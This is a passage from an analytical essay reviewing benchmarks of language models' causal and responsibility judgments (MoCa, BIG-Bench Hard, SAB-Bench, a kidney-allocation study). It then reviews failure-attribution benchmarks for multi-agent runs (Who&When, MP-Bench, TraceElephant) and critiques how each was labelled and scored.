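The researchers counted a story as a clear yes if more than 60% of people said yes, as a clear no if fewer than 40% did, and as ambiguous otherwise. There were 48 clear yeses, 50 clear noes and 46 ambiguous stories, so nearly a third of the stories divided people, even though psychologists wrote them to be short and explicit. Only 25 people voted on each story, so some stories are probably in the wrong group. If the whole population were evenly divided on a story, 25 people would still produce a clear yes or a clear no about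 23% of the time.

The models had to match this three-way verdict. GPT-4, the best of them, did so on 43.1% of the stories, or 62 out of 144. Always answering "no" would have matched on 50 stories (34.7%), and several models did no better than that. For older models, the researchers calculated the probability of a "yes" and applied the same cut-offs. They asked chat models to name one of the three categories, and they warn against comparing the two groups. These models are now long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

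The models also had difficulty with the unambiguous stories. Nie and colleagues measured how well the models distinguished the clear yeses from the clear noes, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.61, and the best model scored 0.67.

A single score doesn't show why a model disagrees with people. Two experts therefore labelled each story for six factors: whether the causes were joint or redundant, whether the agent knew what they were doing, which kind of norm was involved, whether the event was normal, whether it was an action or an omission, and when it happened. The effect of a factor is then a difference between two averages:

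Δ = average "yes" in stories with the attribute − average "yes" in stories without it

Each person's answer counts as 1 or 0, while a model is scored by the probability it gives to "yes". If people said yes 60% of the time about abnormal events and 35% of the time about normal ones, Δ would be 0.25. The actual human effect was about that size, with people about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal.

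OpenAI's text-davinci-003 showed a stronger preference for abnormal events than people did, while small models such as Alpaca-7B showed no such preference. People, GPT-4 and the first version of Claude leaned towards "yes" for violations of prescriptive norms, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned strongly towards "yes" for violations of statistical norms.

These effects call for caution. The method comes from surveys in which researchers assign attributes at random, so that nothing else differs on average. Here the attributes came with the stories, and stories about rules may differ from stories about habits in many other ways. The results for Alpaca-7B hint at this problem. It showed a human-like preference for prescriptive norms, although it made no distinction between normal and abnormal events. If the model doesn't respond to violations, it can hardly be responding to the kind of norm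 violated, so some other feature of the stories probably produced the preference.

The larger models seemed to understand the stories. When Nie and colleagues asked models to explain ten of their mistaken causal judgments, a small model got the facts of the story wrong in eight of them, and GPT-4 in none. In a separate test, text-davinci-002 identified the causal factors in the stories with 85.5% accuracy when given a few examples. These models apparently identified the same factors as people but weighted them differently.

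Nie and colleagues also tried to recreate the variety of human opinion by assigning 25 personas, such as a liberal activist, to text-davinci-003. The model's causal judgments barely changed. Assigning roles to one model is therefore probably a poor way to simulate a divided panel of reviewers, at least on questions of cause.

### How a 51–49 vote becomes a yes

Unlike MoCa, the more widely used test BIG-Bench Hard has no category for stories that divide people. It consists of 23 tasks that were difficult for language models, one of which is a set of 187 short stories, 141 about causes and 46 about intentions. The answers come from published experiments with human participants. Each answer is either yes or no, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a 51–49 vote produces the same "yes" as a 100–0 vote.

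The average human score on this test is 69.6%, although the best person got everything right. The low average is mostly a result of the scoring, which counts the majority's answer as correct. When 51% of people say yes to a story, the other 49% are wrong. If the people who take the test resemble the people who supplied the votes, their average score will equal the average size of the majority. A score of 69.6% therefore suggests that the average majority was around 70%.

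This makes the human average a low standard. If exactly 70% of people gave the majority answer on every story, the majority vote of three people answering separately would match the official answer 78% of the time. GPT-4 scored 66.8% by itself and 75.5% with a method that Zhang and colleagues designed. They conclude that such a method can replicate human consensus without experts or crowd workers, but three ordinary people taking a vote might do about as well.

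The overall scores also hide a weakness on causal questions. GPT-4o answered only 55% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the intention questions. No model can get credit for recognising that people are split on a case, because "people disagree about this" always counts as wrong.

### Rules that imitate the majority

The method behind GPT-4's improvement is called HCR-Reasoner, and it combines the Halpern–Pearl definition with findings from psychology. First, a language model lists the events that might have caused the outcome, notes which of them happened and in what order, and marks the one that the question is about. Then it decides five things about each event: whether it was an actual cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, whether the outcome needed it, whether it was enough by itself, whether it broke a norm, and whether an agent did it on purpose while foreseeing the result.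 A set of rules turns those findings into a verdict:

- **Necessary and sufficient:** the event is a cause.
- **Sufficient but not necessary:** the event is one of several redundant causes. The earliest one counts. If they happened at the same moment, the model compares how responsible each was, considering norms and intentions.
- **An actual cause but not sufficient:** the event is one of several joint causes. It counts if it broke a norm or was intentional. Otherwise it counts only if its place in the sequence makes it more responsible than all the others.
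- **Neither an actual cause nor sufficient:** the event is not a cause.

Kate's failure to oil the machine falls under the third rule, because the breakdown also required Janet's failure to oil it. Kate broke no norm, but the researchers marked her omission as intentional, so it counts as a cause. Janet's omission was unintentional but broke a norm, so it also counts. Under these rules, the verdict on Kate depends on her noticing that the machine had not been oiled. If she hadn't noticed, it would depend on whether her omission came before or after Janet's, which seems a strange basis for the verdict.

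The rules also leave out some of what the human experiments found. When causes are redundant, people rate an event as less of a cause if it breaks a norm, but HCR-Reasoner leaves this comparison to the model. Two sample explanations show how inconsistent the results can be. In one, Billy and Suzy set off a motion detector together, although Billy had orders to stay away. The model finds them equally responsible and concludes that Billy was a cause. In the other, three people order coffee, and any one order would have made the shop profitable that day. One of them, Drew, doesn't usually order on Tuesdays. The model finds him no more responsible than the other two and concludes that he was not a cause.

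For a larger test, the researchers built HCR-Bench. They kept 133 stories from BIG-Bench Hard and made 30 more by asking about a different event in an existing story. GPT-4o then produced 930 new versions by moving a story's causal structure to a new setting, bringing the total to 1,093 stories. The new versions kept the original answers.

| Accuracy on HCR-Bench | Model alone | With HCR-Reasoner |
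|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7% | 64.8% |

On its own, DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored barely above the 53.8% that always answering "yes" would get. Telling other models to think step by step did not reliably help either. Listing the events and their properties did not improve GPT-4o's score, but also giving it the rules raised the score by almost ten points. Consistent with the MoCa results, the models can find the relevant facts but don't combine them the way people do unless someone tells them how.

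The gains look less impressive given how the researchers checked the benchmark. They applied their rules to the annotated properties of all the rewritten stories, and the rules gave the official answer every time, so anyone who annotates those stories the same way and follows the rules will get a perfect score. But four people who answered 100 questions from the benchmark scored between 60% and 69%. HCR-Bench therefore tests how well a model applies one theory, and it is weaker evidence that the theory predicts people's judgments. Stories from a new experiment would test that better.

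The researchers also found signs that some models were taking shortcuts. They estimated how much each property contributed to getting the final answer right. Necessity should have contributed nothing by itself, because the rules use it only to sort events into groups, but all the other properties should have mattered. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to this pattern. GPT-4 had the highest score and its answers looked the most human, but it relied heavily on necessity and made little use of actual causation, so it was not really following the account of human reasoning it had received.

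### An order passed down the line

In a chain of command, people contribute to a harm because someone else told them to. For example, a general running an artillery exercise orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets the platoon leader pick which. Workers are cleaning inside building A. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader does and orders a strike on A anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows, and the strike injures the workers.

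All three contributed, and each has a different excuse. The general had the most authority but did not know anyone was inside. The soldier knew but was under orders. The platoon leader knew and chose freely, and so has the weakest excuse. It is harder to say how much responsibility is left for the other two. A planning agent that gives a loose instruction to a coding agent raises a similar problem.

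The example comes from Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. Their benchmark, SAB-Bench, has separate questions on how responsible each person is and how much blame they deserve, each answered as none, low, medium or high. Some scenarios are invented and vary the agents' intentions, freedom, knowledge, control and duties. Others are rewritten from real disputes posted on Reddit. Two experts in social psychology supplied the answers.

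Yu and colleagues tested 32 models. Grok-4.3 agreed with the experts most often, giving the same answer 58% of the time on average across the two kinds of question. On the responsibility questions it scored 56%, compared with about 41% for always giving the most common answer. The models were better at ranking people than at choosing the exact level, especially for blame. For example, a model might correctly rate the platoon leader as more to blame than the soldier, but place both one level too high.

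Chains of command were harder than most scenarios. The correlation between Grok-4.3's ranking of who was more responsible and the experts' ranking was 0.67 when nobody had authority over anyone else, but 0.32 in chains of command. The problem was mainly with responsibility, since Grok-4.3's accuracy on blame in chains of command was 62%, as high as anywhere in the benchmark. Perhaps it is easier to say that a soldier under orders deserves little blame than to say how responsible that soldier is.

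These scores cover only questions on which the two experts agreed, because Yu and colleagues removed the 1,161 of the original 8,800 that the experts answered differently. This makes exact scoring possible, but it excludes many of the cases where a model's answer would be most interesting. They removed 17% of the questions about real disputes and 11% of those about invented scenarios, so the benchmark also became a little less like real life.

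The filter also misses some split cases. If experts were evenly divided between "low" and "medium" on a question, two of them would agree half the time by chance. The question would stay in the benchmark with an answer that another pair of experts might reverse. Some of the models' errors are probably on such questions, but two experts are too few to tell how many.

### What models represent internally

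Answers alone don't show whether a model takes account of a duty or just associates certain words with guilt. Yu and colleagues therefore studied the hidden states of five small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Hidden states are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the hidden state just before the model gave its answer, whether, for example, the person in the question had acted intentionally. For the invented scenarios, they trained the classifier on seven types of situation and tested it on an eighth, so that it could not succeed by memorising a plot.

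The models identified intention and obligation most accurately. The three larger models approached 90% accuracy on these, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower on whether the person could have foreseen the harm, particularly in the two smallest models.

A classifier may pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used it, the researchers shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that the classifier associated with, for example, a stronger obligation, and checked whether the model then assigned more responsibility or blame. They compared the result with no change, a random change of the same size, and a change in a direction learned from scrambled labels. Changes to intention and obligation had the expected effect in all five models, for both kinds of question, when made about 60% or 80% of the way through the model's layers. The results for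 knowledge, freedom and control varied more between models.

Obligation here means a duty to prevent the harm, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a prescriptive norm affects a model's judgment internally. It does not show that the effect is the right size. Llama-3.2-1B was one of the five models that responded as expected, but it agreed with the experts on only about 14% of the responsibility questions, which is worse than choosing among the four answers at random. The findings also may not apply to much larger models.

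### The same judgment, a different decision

A model can also agree with people about responsibility but disagree about what should follow from it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested this with stories about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has always lived healthily. Patient B drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly, which may have contributed to the disease. The study gave 12 models questions from an earlier study of people, and tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

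The models and people gave almost the same mean rating for how responsible Patient B was for the behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But the models rated it much less Patient B's *fault* for not getting the kidney. When asked who should get it, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, compared with 9.4% of answers from reasoning models and 24.7% from other models. Most models favoured choosing at random. The models also rated a decision based on past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9).

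When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that most of the models that rated Patient B as highly responsible and still chose at random had mentioned that responsibility before setting it aside for reasons of fairness. Many ethicists would agree with them, so the gap between the models' ratings and their choices is not obviously a fault. But because of this gap, a company can't use a test of a model's causal or responsibility judgments to predict what the same model will recommend afterwards.

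Ignorance of the risks also affected the models' ratings more than people's. In some versions Patient B knew the risks, in others the information was easy to find, and in others neither Patient B nor most of the community had access to it. People's ratings hardly changed across these versions, but the models assigned much less responsibility and fault to a patient who could not have known. The models' ratings were about as low for a patient who had received false advice, whether from a person or an AI agent. An AI judge with the same tendency might blame an operator less than human reviewers would if the operator approved a harmful command because an agent had described it as safe.

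People's answers to the allocation question varied more than those of most models. Nearly 30% of people chose at random and about 3% chose Patient B. Most model configurations gave the same answer almost every time. Llama-4-Scout was at the opposite extreme, almost always choosing Patient A and never choosing at random. Asking one model repeatedly would therefore give a false impression of agreement on a question that divides people.

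### From short stories to agent runs

Models trained on human writing do not necessarily share human habits of causal judgment. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on a more abstract task, using the same questions about an effect with two independent causes. If a lawn is wet, for example, either rain or a sprinkler could explain it, and learning that it rained should make the sprinkler less likely. People tend to adjust too little and to treat one cause as evidence of the other, even after reading that the two are independent, but most models made neither mistake.

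The models were also more inclined to treat the stated causes as the whole explanation, while people allowed for causes that nobody had mentioned. An AI judge that reads logs may therefore be less likely to speculate, but also less likely to suspect that a missing permission setting was the real problem. The study's questions were about probabilities and did not involve broken rules or blame, so it can't settle how models treat norms.

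The kind of error also depends on the model. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), reports that GPT models have tended to find causal links that weren't there, while Qwen models have often refused to infer a link even when the text supported it. It also describes models that did well at choosing a cause in a text of a few sentences, but much worse at judging the strength of several causes in a long one. A real run is much more like the long text than like the story of Janet and Kate.

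No published study seems to take a recorded agent run, change only whether one step broke a rule, and measure how an AI judge's verdict changes. There also seem to be no published results on these stories for the strongest models now in use. SAB-Bench is recent, but it mostly includes smaller versions of the best-known commercial models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since many of the original stories have been public for years, a new model might repeat answers from its training data.

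The missing experiment would not be hard to do. Researchers could take a failed run in which two steps were both necessary for the failure, and add an instruction forbidding one of them. A judge that responds as people do should then name that step as the cause more often. Researchers could repeat the test with a run in which either step alone would have been enough. In that case, a judge that responds as people do should name the forbidden step less often, whereas one that only looks for violations would still pick it. A third version could forbid something irrelevant, such as a style of file name, to see whether that also changes the judge's answer.

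## Failed runs of agent teams: one faulty step or several

Researchers who study recorded agent runs have mostly tested whether a judge can find the step that made a run fail, which is more basic than testing the influence of a broken rule. Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that set the pattern, contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Most of these systems are small teams that software assembled for a task, and their runs average fewer than 10 steps. The other runs average almost 30 steps and come from Magentic-One, a human-designed team in which an orchestrator agent instructs specialists such as a web-browsing agent.

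In one of the short runs described in *Who Broke the System?*, a user asks how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, according to Wikipedia. A "recycling expert" (a language model with that role) repeatedly fails to find the price of a bottle there. A "validation expert" then uses an assumed price. It later points out that someone should check Wikipedia again, but the run ends with a wrong answer based on the assumed price.

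Every run in Who&When has one correct answer, which consists of the decisive step and the agent that took it. Liao and colleagues also look for the decisive step. The rule for identifying it applies only to incorrect actions and assumes that everything before the corrected step stays the same.

The annotators read the logs and imagined what a correction would have changed, without actually replacing any actions. This is not always easy. The step labeled decisive in the bottle run is the validation expert's use of an assumed price. But if the recycling expert had found the real price, nobody would have needed to assume one, so the failed search seems to pass the same test, and it came earlier. The label is defensible only if the search was not an error, perhaps because the price was impossible to find.

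Several annotators labelled the runs independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed on one answer for each run. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *DoVer* that the annotators were uncertain about 15–30% of the labels and that their initial disagreement averaged about 20%. The published labels don't show this uncertainty or disagreement.

### Three ways to read a log

Who&When introduced three methods for an AI judge. In the first, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step as the cause of the failure. This takes a single request, and the log includes how the run ended, but the judge can miss details when the log is long.

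In the second method, the judge sees the log one step at a time and stops as soon as it concludes that the decisive error has occurred. It can concentrate on each step, but it can't take later steps into account, and it has to reread everything so far each time. For a log with 30 steps of equal length, that can mean reading 465 steps' worth of text instead of 30. The judge may also stop too early. If the decisive error is at step 20 and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping at each earlier step, it will reach step 20 only about 38% of the time.

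The third method is binary search. The judge says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. A log with 32 steps takes five questions, but the judge can't recover from a wrong answer. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, all five will be right only 33% of the time.

Reading the whole log at once gave the best accuracy for naming the agent, 53.5%. Reading one step at a time gave the best accuracy for naming the step, 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps, and a judge that picks the wrong step may still pick one by the right agent.

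The best method seems to depend on the model and the set-up. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a later benchmark, TraceElephant. As the judge, GPT-4o found the right step in 28% of runs when it read the whole log and in 17% when it read step by step. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on two of TraceElephant's three groups of runs and found the opposite. In one group, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy was 15% with the whole log and 29% step by step.

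### What later judges reach

The original scores are out of date. Jin and colleagues tested ordinary judges and also trained a small network to find the decisive step from a larger model's hidden states. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models without special training. Both studies used Who&When and counted an answer as correct only if it named the exact step.

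| Correct step on Who&When | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess (Jin and colleagues) | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log (Jin and colleagues) | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step (Jin and colleagues) | 32% | 19% |
| Trained network (Jin and colleagues) | 45% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Zheng and colleagues) | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46% | 39% |
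| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 51% | 36% |

The percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the difference between 25% and 39% on long logs is only four runs. These models are clearly better than the early judges, but we can't rank them reliably from the table. They named the correct agent in 57% to 82% of long logs.

Judges do worst when the error comes early. In the Magentic-One runs of TraceElephant, they correctly identified 8% of the decisive steps that came early in a run, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those late in the run. An early planning mistake may look harmless until something fails much later. According to *Who Broke the System?*, agents that check results or retrieve information are among those most often wrongly blamed, because earlier mistakes first become visible in their work. These agents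 are also among those most often at fault, so blaming them is partly a reasonable guess. People also tend to favour recent events when they pick a cause, which would lead to the same mistake here.

### Doubts about the labels

A judge can get a low score because it is wrong, because it misunderstood the task, or because the label is wrong. Ma and colleagues found evidence of all three. When they numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the long logs rose from 6% to 24%. Many of its earlier mistakes therefore had little to do with causal reasoning.

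They then reviewed 29 of the runs themselves and considered the label uncertain in 14. There were three reasons, and some runs had more than one:

- In nine runs, the team had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors.
- In five, the problem lay between two agents, and blaming only one of them seemed wrong.
- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

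One run shows both of the first two problems. The team made four attempts to find a web page, the first by scrolling and the second by using a calendar. During the second attempt, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. A correct instruction would have helped, but the browsing agent should also have reported that it couldn't follow the one it got. Even if one could decide which of the two agents was at fault, something also went wrong in each of the other three attempts.

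GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 runs that the reviewers considered certain, but in only 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o matched it in 44% and 24%, respectively. One would expect this if a stronger judge is right more often and some labels are wrong. But the sample is small, and Ma and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the models' answers with the labels, so they may have been quicker to doubt a label that the models had not matched.

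### Three experts and 289 runs

If a label hides a real disagreement, one solution is to publish the disagreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called MP-Bench. The researchers hired three experts with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI, after an interview and a trial task. Each expert independently read the same 289 runs and decided whether each step was "failure-inducing". For each step they marked, they also explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

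Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that if one expert marked a step, there was a 48% chance that a given colleague had marked it too. The figures exclude steps that nobody marked, so the experts agreed about the runs as a whole more often than the figures suggest.

In and colleagues explain the disagreement with an example of a team working on a user's question. One analyst expects the team to search the web first, so considers it a failure when an agent starts by writing code. Another analyst thinks code is an acceptable way to start and looks for the failure in a later step, such as a mistake in the code.

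These two analysts may agree about every fact, including what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. Suppose both accept that either an initial web search or better code would have produced the right answer. Both steps then pass the but-for test. The Who&When rule would pick the earlier step only if it was *incorrect*, and the second analyst doesn't think that starting with code was incorrect. Applying the rule therefore requires a standard for how agents should work, which is a kind of prescriptive norm, and the log doesn't contain one. Re-running the task from each step wouldn't settle the matter either, since both corrections might lead to the right answer.

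This is a real split case, but it is unclear how many of the experts' disagreements are like it. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which is about errors in medical answers, distinguishes three reasons why annotators differ: someone missed something, someone entered the wrong label, or they really disagree. An adjudicator can review the differences to determine which reason applies. In and colleagues instead treat a mark by a single expert as that expert's perspective.

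The experts' instructions make this interpretation doubtful. The benchmark is about the causes of failure, but the experts had to label each action "correct" or "incorrect". They also had to mark every repetition of the same mistake, and the instructions allowed for runs that ended with the right answer. If one expert marked every small slip and another marked only serious errors, their labels would often differ even if they agreed about what caused the failure.

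People also disagree about where an error is when the question leaves less room for interpretation. Annotators in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) read models' written reasoning and looked for the first step that made a false claim about, for example, the mathematics or physics of a problem. In a pilot with 18 pieces of reasoning, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether there was an error, but only 43% on the exact step. The biggest source of disagreement in their discussions was exploratory reasoning, where it is not obvious whether the model is committing to a claim or trying it out. The study deliberately did not ask which step was *most responsible* for the answer, because that would have required another, less reliable judgment.

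Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that several answers are equally good. The study also suggests that MP-Bench's experts might have disagreed even more if they had been asked directly about causes.

### Scoring a judge against a ranking

In MP-Bench, a judge doesn't have to match a single step. The benchmark ranks the steps in a run by the share of experts who marked them, and the judge also produces a ranking. In the main tests, each model read a run three times, and the steps it named most often came first. The score is a standard measure from web search called nDCG, which gives more credit for placing an important item near the top:

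DCG = Σ gain(r) / log₂(r + 1)

Here r is a position in the judge's ranking. The gain grows exponentially with agreement in one version of the measure and linearly in another. The score is the judge's DCG divided by the DCG of the ideal ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose all three experts mark step 4, two mark step 9, and one marks step 12. For this illustration, let the exponential gain be 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of experts who marked the step, so the three steps are worth 7, 3 and 1. The ideal ranking has a DCG of 7 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 9.39. A judge that names only step 4 scores 7/9.39, or 0.75. With the linear gain, the steps would instead be worth 3, 2 and 1.

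| The judge's ranking | Exponential gain | Linear gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9, 4, 12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 7 (marked by nobody), 4, 9, 12 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 4, 9, 12, then two steps marked by nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Who&When's scoring would give a judge no credit for naming step 9 if the official label were step 4. MP-Bench gives partial credit, which is fairer if both answers are defensible. It also gives some credit for step 12, even if the one expert who marked it made a mistake.

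The last row shows another weakness. Wrong steps lower the score only if they come before better ones, so a judge can add false accusations at the end of its list without penalty. This is tolerable for a developer who will check the list from the top, but it would be less acceptable in an incident review where each step is attributed to a named person.

### Were the models ever bad at the task?

In and colleagues conclude that models had done badly in earlier tests because of the benchmarks, not because they lacked the ability. On MP-Bench, most models did much better than chance:

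| Average score, exponential gain, top five steps | Long runs | Short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

On short runs, o3-mini scored 0.39 against 0.31 for a random ranking, and with the linear gain it did slightly worse than random. The paper's claim that every model is substantially better than chance therefore isn't quite right.

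It is also hard to tell whether 0.44 is a good score. In the example above, a judge gets 0.75 just by naming the step that all the experts marked, although not every run has such a step. The natural comparison would be the score one expert gets when measured against the other two, but In and colleagues don't report it.

Part of the improvement over Who&When comes from the scoring. A judge is more likely to be right when it can match any of three experts than when it has to match one agreed label. A random ranking benefits too, so the comparison with chance is essential, but that comparison doesn't show whether a judge finds the steps that matter most. A simpler test would be to count how often the judge ranks a step first when all three experts marked it.

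Progress on Who&When is another reason to doubt the conclusion. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested found the labelled step in 43–52% of the short logs, far above chance. Better models would have no way to predict mostly arbitrary labels. Some of the models may have seen the labels in training, since the benchmark has been public since 2025, but the simplest explanation is that older models were worse at the task. The labels could still be flawed enough to lower the scores of good judges, as the review by Ma and colleagues suggests.

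Inserting an error into a run that was going well is one way to avoid disputed labels. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. When Jin and colleagues trained their network on such runs, it found the inserted error in 91% of new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step without such training, found it in 64%. Both did far worse on Who&When. But random guessing scores 26% on the runs with inserted errors, and these errors may be easier to spot than natural ones or come with surface cues that give them away. So the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to bad labels.

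Another explanation, from Zheng and colleagues, is that a model's hidden states contain information about which step was faulty, but that information doesn't reach its answer. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of seven small open models. The classifiers found the step labelled as faulty in 37–48% of short logs, while the models found it in at most 24% when asked in the usual ways. When the researchers strengthened the connection between the parts of a model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that produce its answer, accuracy on short logs rose to 22–38%.

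The classifiers, though, were trained on labelled runs, unlike the models they were compared with. A classifier could do well by learning what kind of step annotators tend to mark, which is information the model might not have. The second experiment is better evidence, since it uses the model's own output, but the researchers also used labelled runs to choose which parts to connect. These results also have little bearing on the large commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect their hidden states.

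### Several samples, several models

A judge that reads the same run repeatedly may blame a different step each time. In and colleagues think this variation reflects different perspectives, like those of the experts. Increasing the number of readings from three to ten helped in most cases. On long runs, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.45 to 0.48 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.46, but GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on short runs.

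They also recommend setting the model's sampling temperature above zero so that its answers vary, but their results hardly support this. GPT-5.1 scored the same at zero as at the highest temperature, and Claude's score rose by only 0.004. Only the small Qwen3-8B clearly benefited.

Combining three different models that each read a run once worked better than having one model read it three times. The combinations scored up to 0.50 on long runs and 0.82 on short ones, while the best single model scored 0.44 and 0.79. Answers also varied more between models than between one model's repeated readings. This is a good practical reason to use judges from several developers, especially since one model's repeated answers can hide how divided people are, as in the kidney study.

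A vote among several people with independent errors is usually more accurate than one person's answer, even when the question has only one right answer. Mixed models could help for the same reason, so any improvement from mixing them doesn't show that the models have different valid perspectives.

There is less evidence on the models' explanations. GPT-5.1 combined the experts' reasons into one text, did the same for each judge's reasons, and scored from 1 to 10 how well the two matched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 7.95 on long runs and 8.23 on short ones. GPT-5.1 was also one of the judges, and it ranked itself first on short runs with 8.25. When GPT-4.1 or Claude did the scoring instead, the order of the models barely changed. That rules out a strong bias towards a model's own answers, but all three might score plausible explanations too highly. The researchers report only that they inspected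 the scores manually and found them reliable. A good check would be to have the graders score convincing explanations that blame the wrong step.

### Agreement through discussion

Chen and colleagues returned to single labels in TraceElephant, but produced them more carefully. Three annotators with experience in debugging agent teams first labelled failed runs independently and noted when they were unsure. They then discussed every run that any of them had been unsure about until everyone agreed, without taking majority votes. Finally, each of them checked some of the others' labels. In total, they labelled 220 runs, each with one agent and one step.

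The annotators agreed fairly well even before the discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. These figures are not comparable with MP-Bench's percentages, which don't correct for chance and come from a different task. Still, there are good reasons to expect more agreement here, since the annotators shared a definition of what to look for and had to pick one step instead of marking everything that was wrong.

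They also had more information. Who&When's logs show what each agent produced, but not the prompt and context it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of its runs, nobody can reliably identify the cause from those logs alone. For one run, they recovered the missing inputs by running the system again, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. TraceElephant includes the inputs. With the full record, a GPT-4o judge that could look up parts of it found the right step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs.

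Some disagreements thus come from a poor record rather than different perspectives. This may also be true of MP-Bench. Its annotation guide describes a log of each agent's actions but doesn't mention the inputs, so the experts may have had to guess what an agent knew.

TraceElephant's definition of the decisive step is different too. Who&When uses the earliest correction that would have saved the run, whereas Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable:

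t* = min{t : every feasible continuation after step t fails}

Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should have caught it lets it through. Under Who&When's rule, the first agent is at fault, because correcting its step would have saved the run. TraceElephant assigns the fault to the verifier, because the run could still have succeeded until the verifier missed the error.

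The formula alone doesn't guarantee this result. It is also *feasible* that another agent notices the invented fact by luck after the verifier misses it, in which case failure was not yet inevitable. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by asking whose role it was to correct the mistake, so their rule depends on duties, much as people's judgments do when they decide who caused a machine to break down by not oiling it.

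Under Who&When's rule, the deleted customer table is blamed on the planner's vague instruction at the start of the chain. Under TraceElephant's, it is blamed on the operator at the end, who had to approve the command and was the last person able to stop it. Annotators could agree completely under either rule, but their agreement would show only that they had applied the rule consistently, not that it was the right one for deciding who should be held responsible for the loss.

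A judge may also score lower because it applies a different benchmark's definition of the decisive step. Jin and colleagues use Who&When's definition and the same trained network for both benchmarks. The network found 45% and 33% of the labelled steps in Who&When's two groups of runs, but 36% and 27% in the two groups from TraceElephant. Some of the additional errors on TraceElephant may be steps that would be correct under Who&When's definition.

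### What a forced consensus gains and loses

Discussion helps annotators correct mistakes. An annotator who overlooked a tool's error message will usually change their mind when a colleague points it out, and nothing of value is lost. Annotators can also discover that they have understood the instructions differently. A single label makes scoring simple and gives training a clear target. For a developer who only wants to know what to repair first, an answer that three competent people accept may be enough.

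The same discussion can also remove a disagreement that should have stayed. If two analysts differ about whether agents should start with a web search, one of them may give in because the benchmark requires a single answer. The label then looks the same as one that was obvious from the start. A judge that gives the other analyst's answer is marked wrong, and a judge trained on the label learns one group's preference about strategy as if it were a fact about causes. In a dispute over who should pay for a failure, that preference could decide the outcome without anyone noticing.

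Keeping every independent vote also has a drawback, because annotators' mistakes then look like differences of opinion. Three annotators are also too few to measure how much people disagree, as are the two experts behind SAB-Bench.

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers first used about 50 trial items to find and fix unclear instructions. Five people then labelled each real item independently, and the researchers kept their disagreements. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, which suggests that the instructions were reasonably clear and that most of the remaining disagreement was about borderline cases.

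A similar procedure would suit agent runs. Annotators would agree on a definition, label the runs separately using the full record, and then discuss their differences to correct mistakes, without having to agree at the end. Chen and colleagues already had most of what this requires, including independent first labels and notes on which ones were uncertain.

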